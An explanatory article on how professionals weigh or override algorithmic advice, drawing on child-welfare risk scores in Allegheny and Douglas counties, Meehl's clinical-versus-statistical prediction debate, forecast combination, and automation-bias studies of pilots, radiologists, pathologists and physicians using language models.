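# How professionals should use algorithmic advice: override, reliance and automation bias

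## What is the difference between overriding a tool and weighing a colleague's advice?

Algorithmic advice is a score, classification, recommendation or argument that a computer system gives to a person who then makes the decision. Doctors receive it about diagnoses, judges about whether a defendant will return to court, and child protection workers about which families to visit. Organisations use it in two broad ways. In the tool model, the output is a default or reference that the professional may accept or override. In the colleague model, the professional weighs the output as one opinion among others while still forming a judgement. The name comes from a study of police officers in Berlin and Amsterdam, which used the phrase "algorithmic colleague".

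Child protection is a good place to see the difference, because two American counties have attached different rules to closely related software.

### One report under two sets of rules

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of these meetings. One report alleged physical and supervisory neglect of a boy. The team did not think it warranted a visit, but the risk score was 19 on a scale from 1 to 20. Higher scores mean a greater predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A caseworker argued that 19 was too high because nothing in the report suggested that the boy was malnourished, he had soap to wash with, and he had eventually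 got home from school that day. The team closed the report.

Under the county's procedure, teams weighed the score as they would a colleague's advice. The county told them to read the family's history and the new report, discuss them, and reach a first assessment before opening the score and factoring it in. Training made clear that no score required a particular action. Sometimes the score did influence a team. In a case of possible physical abuse, the caseworkers had decided against an investigation when they saw a score of 16. One of them then reconsidered the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out something worse, and the team changed its decision.

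Suppose a call screener in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received the same neglect report. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse as the statute defines it, but the county can choose whether to investigate neglect. Since August 2016, its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to make that choice. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules as of April 2019. If a report scored above 17 and included a child of 16 or under, staff saw a "High-Risk Protocol" notice and investigation became the default. A supervisor could still close the report, but had to override the default and justify that in writing. With a score that high, the soap and the safe return from school might be as good a reason to close the report as in Colorado, but the supervisor would have to write it down.

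The county's own description of the tool sounds much more like the colleague model. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) says that the score is only additional information and should never override a worker's clinical judgement. Practice matched this description for most reports. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, 24% of reports fell under the high-risk default and 4% under a recommendation to close. For the other 72%, staff saw a score with no default or recommendation attached and had full discretion. The same software therefore fell under the tool model for some calls and came close to the colleague model for others, depending on the rule the county had attached to the score.

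### Timing, justification and weight

The distinction between a tool and a colleague combines three questions that an organisation can answer separately: when the advice arrives, who must justify disagreement, and how much weight the advice gets.

A tool's output, like a colleague's opinion, can come after a professional has formed a view. In Allegheny County, screeners review the report and the family's records before they run the tool, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) explain in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a screener reading aloud a relative's account of a filthy house and cocaine use, then scrolling down, clicking a button and learning that the family was high risk. The order matters because a figure that people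 see first can pull their later judgement towards it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring.

Staff can also be required to justify disagreeing with a tool in only one direction. In Allegheny, a supervisor had to approve closing a high-risk report, but Rittenhouse and colleagues note that staff needed no such approval to investigate a family under the low-risk notice. Douglas County imposed no formal burden, but there was an informal one, because members of one team worried that a supervisor might reverse their decision to close a report "because of the score".

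Weight describes what people do with advice, whatever the rules require. Researchers often borrow a set-up from the study of human advice, in which a "judge" gives a first answer, hears from an "advisor" and answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two common measures. The switch fraction, for yes-or-no answers, is how often people drop their first answer for the advice. The weight of advice, for answers on a scale, is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. A screener who would have rated a family's risk at 8 but settles on 13 after seeing the tool's score of 18 has given the advice a weight of (13 − 8) / (18 − 8), or one half.

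A default may have rather little influence on decisions. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff went along with 61% of the flags that made investigation the default between December 2016 and November 2018. Conversely, a professional who is free to ignore an opinion can adopt it entirely.

### The forms advice takes

What it means to disagree with advice depends partly on the form of the advice. A *score*, such as 12 out of 20, places a case on a scale and leaves the reader to decide which scores call for action, which can be hard. One Douglas caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what to make of it. A *category*, such as "high risk", sets the threshold for the reader but hides whether the case scored 18 or 20. A *recommended action* is a claim about what the agency should do rather than about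 the family. For example, Allegheny's low-risk notice read "recommended screen out", the local term for closing a report without investigation.

An *alert* also determines when a professional is prompted to act and for whom. *Redefining intelligence* (Van Voorst, 2025), an ethnographic study of hospitals, describes a cardiologist whose screen marked certain heart patients in red, some because they had apparently not taken their medication. She was supposed to call them that morning. Such an alert doesn't prompt doctors to check anyone else, so a doctor who assumes that unmarked patients are safe will miss a patient the system failed to flag. The cardiologist did not feel bound by the red marks. She spoke of negotiating with "my digital colleague" until they reached a sound decision, which suggests that professionals can treat even an alert as an opinion to weigh.

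Language models can now argue for their advice in conversation. A screener could ask one whether a neglect report warrants a visit, read several paragraphs of reasons, and then ask why a ten-year-old conviction should still count against the father. Reasons give the professional something to check, which a score of 19 alone does not, but they can also persuade when they shouldn't. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, found that the features of an explanation that predicted a correct answer differed from those that people trusted.

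### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

In any of these forms the advice may be right or wrong, and the professional may follow or reject it.

| | The professional follows the advice | The professional rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Reliance is how far a decision follows the advice. It is appropriate when the professional follows good advice but not bad advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives an example of under-reliance in which a doctor dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis.

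Overriding a tool is narrower than weighing advice. It means making a decision that departs from what the algorithm recommended. An Allegheny screener who closed a report with a score of 12 did not override the tool, because that score came with no recommendation. The score may well have influenced the decision, though.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. People can recognise the difference and still fail to act on it. *Human vs Machine*, published by the British innovation foundation Nesta, gives the invented example of Molly, a London social worker who takes a call about a child who has had bruises on her arms and legs over three weeks. The software rates the child low risk, and Molly defers to the rating despite her misgivings.

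To count such outcomes, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without the advice. If the person already agreed with it, the case reveals nothing about reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses two measures, both limited to cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they were wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always switches scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second, a problem that a single average would hide. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* did fairly well on both counts. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct help, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right.

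A raw override rate doesn't measure whether the overrides were correct. Suppose two offices each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and each overrides 30%. The first office rejects all 20 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, and ends with 90 correct decisions. The second rejects 30 right ones and keeps all the wrong ones, and ends with 50.

Allegheny's records allow a better comparison because a software fault made the tool display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff investigated 66% of the reports that carried the "mandatory" flag. The implied 34% override rate could also have come from closing reports at random. But staff investigated only 57% of the reports that were flagged solely because of an incorrect score. They rejected the flag more often when it was an error, which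 is some evidence that they could tell mistaken flags from correct ones.

### Decisions without an answer key

De-Arteaga and colleagues could call a flag wrong because they could recalculate the score. The recalculation doesn't show whether the child was in danger, and often nobody can find that out.

They distinguish diagnostic tasks, in which the truth could in principle be known at the time, from forecasts of what somebody will do. A diagnosis of a fracture is right or wrong when it is made, but a forecast that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court may be good even if that defendant then fails to appear, since it implies that one in five such defendants will. Only a long run of cases can show whether the forecasts are sound.

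Vaithianathan and colleagues concede that true rates of child maltreatment are very difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish. The Allegheny model therefore predicts removal from home, which is itself a decision by the child protection system and the courts. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) also points out that the decision to investigate can change the likelihood of the outcome the model predicts. If a family scores 19, is investigated and keeps its child, the score may have been too high, or the investigation may have helped.

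Even a perfect forecast of risk would not be enough to decide which families to investigate. Agencies cannot visit everyone, and a high-risk family that already sees a social worker may gain nothing from another visit. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another Colorado county, where teams could consult a risk score if they wished and remained free to make their own decisions. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although those teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. One possible explanation, according to Grimon and Mills, is that workers considered how much an investigation would help as well as the level of risk. No one could have marked their individual decisions right or wrong, but randomisation allowed the researchers to judge the arrangement by what happened to the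 children.

### What each model promises

The tool model is meant to provide consistency and a record. A default makes it harder to miss a high-scoring report on a busy morning, and an override leaves a reason that somebody else can examine. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) states that the county documents and reviews overrides of its "mandatory" flags. But following the default requires no explanation, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output instead of seeking or heeding other information. Permission to intervene does not prevent this. In one of the cases that van Voorst studied, hospital staff knew that they were responsible for overseeing an AI system, but they trusted it naively, understood little of how it worked and hardly scrutinized it.

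A professional who treats a tool's output like a colleague's advice is supposed to keep using their own knowledge and take the advice as a reason to look again. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 child welfare practitioners. One said that a score of 20 on a case they had meant to leave alone made them review it again, though it didn't necessarily change their mind. Another treated the tool's output like the advice of an experienced colleague. The danger is that professionals explain the advice away instead of weighing it. Eiermann and colleagues saw no Douglas County team question a score that matched its own view. When the score differed from their view, caseworkers looked for faults in it, such as too much family history or too little context. Some of those objections were fair, since the model used no information from the current report. But a high score changed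 the final decision twice in transcripts that covered 207 reports, some of which the teams screened without a score.

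## When does departing from the advice make a decision better?

When the Douglas County caseworkers looked for faults in a high score, they assumed that their own judgment of the family was more accurate. Researchers have tested such assumptions since the 1920s by comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas have usually done at least as well, so professionals need a specific reason to expect that departing from good advice will improve a decision.

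### Clinicians against formulas

The debate takes its name from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence informally, perhaps with colleagues. In statistical prediction, an explicit procedure such as an equation turns the evidence into a forecast. Meehl wanted to compare these ways of combining evidence, so he assumed that the clinician and the formula had the same data. He also kept to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole.

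The formulas could be very simple. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected the records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. He scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, and added up the points. Of the men Burgess expected to keep to their parole, 86% did, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Of those he expected to violate it, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The margins over the better psychiatrist were tiny, but Burgess's sum produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could call a man's prospects uncertain.

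When Meehl's book appeared, about 20 studies had compared human judgment with a formula, and the formula did as well or better in practically all of them (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). In 1989, *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, reviewed nearly 100 such studies, with much the same result. In one of them, 29 clinicians read the personality test profiles of 861 patients and judged whether each was neurotic or psychotic. They were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them was right 67% of the time. A formula that added three of the test's scales and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

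*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Recht reports that the formulas led by at least five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons, the two were within about five points in 48%, and the clinicians were substantially better in less than 6%. Greater experience didn't close the gap. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the idea that meeting the person gives professionals an advantage.

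These studies mostly compare a clinician's judgment alone with a formula alone. They show that the formula is hard to beat, but they don't settle what happens when a clinician sees its output and is free to depart from it.

### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that statistical rules beat human judgment almost by definition once we judge predictions by their average success. Suppose 100 reports of neglect look identical in the data, and in 30 of them the authorities later remove the child. Predicting "no removal" every time gives 70 correct answers. A caseworker who predicts removal for ten of the families on an uninformative hunch will, on average, get three of those ten and 63 of the other 90 right, for a total of 66.

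More generally, the best prediction for people with the same data depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them and how predictions are scored. To improve on it, the caseworker needs evidence outside the data that identifies a group of families in which more than half will lose a child.

The argument assumes that the formula's rates are roughly correct and still apply. A badly built or outdated formula can perform worse than a sensible person.

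### The broken leg

Meehl gave a famous example of evidence from outside the data. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should put the chance of his going near zero. A broken leg is too rare for the table to cover, but it is easy to verify and will almost certainly keep him from going.

Few facts are that decisive. In the Douglas County neglect case, the boy's soap was information the model lacked. But having soap doesn't reduce a family's risk to zero, and nobody at the meeting could have known how much it should lower a score of 19.

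Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula make too many exceptions, correcting some of its errors but reversing more of its correct conclusions. One reason is that every case has some unusual detail, and a person who dislikes the advice can usually find one. Another is that the formula may already include that detail. A caseworker who lowers a family's score because there have been no recent reports counts that fact twice if the model used past reports.

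Experience may not correct this habit either. Professionals often never learn how their exceptions turned out, and people tend to remember being more certain of the right answer than they were. Dawes and his co-authors also noted that acting on a prediction can help bring about the predicted outcome, which makes a poor judgement look sound.

Meehl asked clinicians who insisted that a case was special, "Why should we care whether you think this one is different". He wanted to count how often clinicians were right when they said so. If they were right less often than the actuarial table, they should follow the table.

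### Overriding only when sure

Suppose an AI model gives yes-or-no advice about a diagnosis and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the doctor feels sure of her own answer. The doctor feels sure in half of her cases and is right in 95% of them. In the other half she is right 65% of the time, so on her own she is right in 80% of all cases. If she follows her own answer when she feels sure and the AI's otherwise, her accuracy is (95 + 90) / 2 = 92.5%, which is higher than the AI's 90% or her own 80%.

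Now suppose that she feels just as sure but is right in only 80% of those cases. The same rule gives (80 + 90) / 2 = 85%, which is worse than following the AI every time. She might never notice, because 85% is still better than the 72.5% she would have achieved without the AI.

The overrides themselves look even worse. Suppose the doctor feels sure in 1,000 of 2,000 cases, and she and the AI make their errors independently. The well-calibrated doctor overrides the AI 140 times and is right in 95 of those cases. The overconfident doctor overrides it 260 times and is right in 80. She is right four times in five when she feels sure, but in fewer than a third of her overrides, because the AI is right 90% of the time and the mistake is usually hers when they disagree.

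*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general rule for cases where the AI is more accurate than the human and the final decision never changes an answer on which they agree. The pair then does better than either alone exactly when its overrides of the AI are right more often than wrong. The paper also examines seven sets of clinical data in which doctors gave an answer, saw AI advice and answered again. Five of the AI systems were simulated. The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, covers cases in which the doctor initially disagreed with the AI and kept their original answer.

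| What the doctors assessed | Doctors alone right | AI alone right | Doctors with AI right | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, on endoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
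| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

In the first four rows, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, most overrides were wrong, and the doctors would have done better to accept the advice every time. In the other three rows, the doctors were more accurate than the AI, though only slightly for the X-rays, and the doctors and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

In Campagner and colleagues' data, radiologists reading knee scans usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, whether or not they were right. When the radiologist was right and the AI wrong, the radiologist gave way in only 21 of 223 cases. When the radiologist was wrong and the AI right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of 284. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the first four rows a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but these counts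 suggest something closer to the reverse, because the radiologists rejected far too much good advice.

### Weighing two estimates

Many professional judgements are quantities, so a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Economists worked out how far it is best to move when they studied how to combine forecasts. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) credits D. J. Reid and the team of J. M. Bates and Clive Granger with developing the first general model in the late 1960s.

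Suppose a doctor and an AI model both estimate how many days patients will stay on a rehabilitation ward, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let *h* be the spread (the standard deviation) of the doctor's errors, *a* the spread of the AI's errors, and *r* the correlation between them. A correlation of 0 means that the doctor's error gives no hint of the AI's, while one near 1 means that they nearly always err together. If the AI's estimate gets weight *w* and the doctor's gets 1 − *w*, the squared spread of the combined error is

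w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)rha.

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, derives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha).

Let the doctor's errors have a spread of 10 days and the AI's a spread of 8.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the AI | Spread with the best weight | Spread with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 6.2 days | 6.4 days |
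| 0.6 | 0.76 | 7.8 days | 8.1 days |
| 0.8 | 1 | 8 days | 8.5 days |

If the doctor expects a stay of 40 days and the AI's estimate is 30, the best combined estimate is about 34 days when their errors are uncorrelated. It is about 32 days when the correlation is 0.6, and 30 days when it is 0.8. At 0.8, the doctor's estimate adds nothing to the AI's, though it would still be useful if the AI broke down.

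If a doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's, her judgment should get more than a third of the weight even when she is clearly less accurate, so ignoring it would waste a good deal of information. This is the strongest argument for treating the AI's advice like a colleague's opinion.

The formula needs numbers that professionals rarely have, especially the correlation. Even forecasters with long records have trouble estimating the weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that these "optimal" weights perform poorly in practice and that simple combinations repeatedly beat sophisticated ones. In the ward example, splitting the difference loses almost no accuracy when the errors are unrelated, but at a correlation of 0.6 it is slightly worse than using the AI alone. It is therefore a safe habit only for people whose evidence really differs from the AI's.

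### Why shared data shrinks the gain

Averaging two estimates improves on using one because their errors partly cancel. But if the doctor and the AI read the same misleading referral letter, both will err in the same direction and averaging their estimates won't help.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI model each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. A flag from one of them puts the chance of disease at only 6.5%, because so many healthy people get false alarms. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI only summarises the X-ray that the doctor has already read, its agreement adds very little, and in the extreme case the chance stays at 6.5%.

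To measure this, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of small clues, some known to the doctor and some to the AI. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse for seeing the advice, but would gain less from it as the overlap grew. Someone who treats the two opinions as independent, as radiologists in one experiment did, counts the shared clues twice. In the model, when the overlap is moderate and the AI is fairly weak, this mistake makes people's decisions worse than if they had never seen the advice.

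Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If a new version extracts more clues from the same records, the share that the doctor already knows will stay about the same.

### Conditions for a useful override

The most dependable reason to depart from advice is private information, which is relevant evidence that the system did not have. A doctor can see that a patient is struggling for breath, and a caseworker can hear a child's voice on the phone. But the professional has to know what information the system receives, and that keeps changing. Meehl's formulas could use only information that someone had turned into numbers, whereas Recht points out that language models can now process detailed electronic health records. If a nurse has typed a patient's broken leg into the notes, the system may already have that information.

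The professional also needs to know when to trust her own judgement, and calibration in the usual sense is not quite enough. A doctor who is 80% confident about every case, and right in 80% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her tell which cases to override. Campagner and colleagues stress the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. People often seem to lack this ability when they use algorithms. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. An organisation that logs overrides and their outcomes can check this for its own staff, as researchers have done with judges.

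A known weakness of the algorithm can also justify an override. Formulas become less accurate as populations change, and Recht notes that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. Other examples are missing records and software faults, like the one that produced wrong scores in Allegheny County. But an override improves decisions only if the professional's own judgment is more accurate than the weakened tool. If an AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% for recent immigrants, a doctor who is right about 65% of them should still follow it. If a weakness affects a whole class of cases, it makes more sense for the organisation to change the rule for that class than to rely on each employee to remember the weakness.

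Sometimes a professional accepts the prediction but rejects the recommendation because the algorithm was built for a different goal. An Allegheny supervisor might accept a report's high score but close it because a social worker already visits the family every week and she doubts an investigation would help. Recht's main objection to letting the formula make the final decision concerns cases like this. Once an organisation picks a measure of success, he argues, the best procedure follows mechanically and ignores whatever the measure omits. He observes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the measure leaves out. The objection is a good one, but people can also use it to excuse a bad prediction after the fact. It is more convincing when the professional names the other goal at the time, so that someone can later check whether the decision served it.

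### How weighing and overriding can lead to the same decision

If professionals used advice perfectly, it would often make no difference whether they thought of it as a tool's output or a colleague's opinion. Suppose an AI model estimates a patient's chance of an infection at 20%, and the hospital treats anyone above 50%, so the recommendation is not to treat. The doctor then notices a rash that the model had no data on. Among patients like this one, the rash is six times as common in those with the infection as in those without it.

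A doctor who weighs the advice starts from the AI's odds of infection, 1 to 4, and multiplies them by six because the rash is six times as common with the infection as without it. That gives 6 to 4, or 60%, so she treats the patient. A doctor who decides whether to override the advice follows it unless the new evidence is more than four times as common with the infection as without it. The rash exceeds that threshold, so she also treats the patient. If the rash were only three times as common, the chance of infection would be 43% and neither doctor would treat.

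The more extreme the AI's estimate, the stronger the evidence needed to override it. If the model had put the chance at 5%, the rash would have needed to be more than 19 times as common. A broken leg would be strong enough evidence, but most details that make a case feel special would not.

The yes-or-no example works the same way. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) treats choosing between a person and an algorithm as a special case of weighting, in which one of them gets all the weight. Its ideal rule is to choose whichever has the lower expected loss in each kind of case. The well-calibrated doctor follows this rule by overriding only when she is sure. The paper adds that people probably don't use algorithmic advice this way.

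When the advice is a quantity, overriding it is equivalent to weighing it only if the software lets the user enter any number. If the ward's system lets the doctor only accept the AI's 30 days or substitute her own 40, she can't combine the two estimates. If their errors are unrelated, accepting the AI's figure every time leaves a spread of 8 days, while combining the estimates could reduce it to 6.2. If she can enter any number, she can override 30 with 34, which gives the AI's advice weight as she would a colleague's.

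## What is automation bias, and how strong is it?

The doctor in the infection example could correct the AI's estimate because she examined the patient and noticed a rash. Automation bias is the habit of following automated output in place of such evidence, and it makes corrections like hers less likely. It leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as could happen with the unmarked patients on the cardiologist's screen.

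### Pilots and their computers

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, while working with NASA to study pilots. Airlines had automated their cockpits partly to reduce human error, and Mosier and Skitka suspected that the computers were also causing new kinds of error.

Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the computer gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

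That experiment could not show how pilots would have done without the computer. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people working with and without a computer aid in a study published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

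Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave correct instructions for 88, no instructions for six, and wrong instructions for six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events for which it gave no instructions, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without an aid. When the aid was wrong, students followed its instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted it.

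The aid improved overall performance, which people often leave out when they quote these error rates. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and the others to 83.68. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses when it was right, but lost about two when it was silent and four when it was wrong. If they had reacted in the same way to a less reliable aid, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20 events in 100. But that calculation treats all events as equal, and in a real aircraft missing one fire could matter more than missing any number of map points.

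A person who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The students scored almost the same, even though they had perfectly reliable instruments in front of them.

### Why people stop checking

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for automation bias, which can operate together. The simplest is a mental shortcut. A pilot would normally compare several readings to find out whether an engine is on fire. But when a warning is usually right, the pilot relies on it instead of checking the readings.

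Another possibility is that people look at the other evidence but give it too little weight. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. She told the students how often each source was right, varied those figures over 18 decisions, and asked which engine they would shut down. They generally chose the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. The bias vanished when both pieces of evidence were in view, which suggests that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look. But pilots seldom have exact reliability figures, and evidence is harder to weigh without them.

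A second mechanism is a shift of attention, which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey made central to their influential 2010 review. In their account, people with several things to do at once turn to the tasks that the machine isn't handling and check the automated one less often. The simulator task fits this account, since the joystick needed constant attention. But if the students with the aid did shift their attention to the joystick, their performance on it didn't benefit, as they kept the target centred no better than the others.

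Eye-tracking can test the role of attention more directly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study, published in July 2026, in which ten readers examined 60 breast scans without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the scans. On these, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, their fixations were slightly less frequent (0.44 a second instead of 0.47) and slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These averages could hide a failure to look at the cancers, but readers may also have looked at some of them and dismissed them.

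The same readers did better with AI on normal scans that it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. If they had simply followed the AI, they would have cleared fewer. The AI displayed a score beside each mark, and some of the scores were very low. Perhaps readers using it became less willing to recall a woman unless the score was high, which would explain why they both missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

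A third possible explanation is that people treat a computer as an authority that knows more than they do. In the simulator, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate did make more errors of both kinds. But exaggerated trust can't fully explain the errors, because the students on average underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

Finally, people may feel less responsible when they share a task. Psychologists have observed that people make less effort in a group than alone ("social loafing"), and a computer may have the same effect as a human teammate. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, but they were asked after the experiment, so some may have been describing what they had just done. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs who used the aid made as many errors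 as people who used it alone, even though both members of each pair were supposed to watch the instruments.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

These explanations come largely from tasks where people could easily read the correct answer off a gauge. A radiologist must interpret the evidence on the screen, so looking again may not settle whether the AI is wrong.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The system suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

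| Radiologists | Number | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had been practising for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the suggestion was wrong, they gave the wrong rating less often than the others did, but still more than half the time. The group had only five people, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

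The 60-percentage-point gap in the table between inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The experiment cannot separate the two because, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, for example, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

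### Pathologists who answered first

Researchers can isolate the harm advice does by recording what professionals think before they see it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with AI estimates in view. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

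In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, AI advice improved experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7% of consultations, an expert who had first given a correct estimate changed it to an incorrect one after receiving wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues call this automation bias, and note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

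Some of the reversals counted by this measure might have happened without AI advice. People who estimate the same quantity twice may give different answers even without advice, and the experts did not do a second round without AI for comparison.

The study also found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as evidence of anchoring, but it could also be good practice, since equal weights are best when the two sources are equally accurate. The experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, which could also be sensible because hurrying made their unaided estimates worse. Calling their use of the advice a bias would require evidence that they gave it more weight than its accuracy justified.

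### Wrong answers from language models

A language model can give wrong advice in fluent, confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such advice would mislead doctors who knew about the technology's faults. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*.

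*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and they could consult an AI model whenever they chose. One group received the model's suggestions unaltered, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the course reduced the problem, because it included no physicians without the training.

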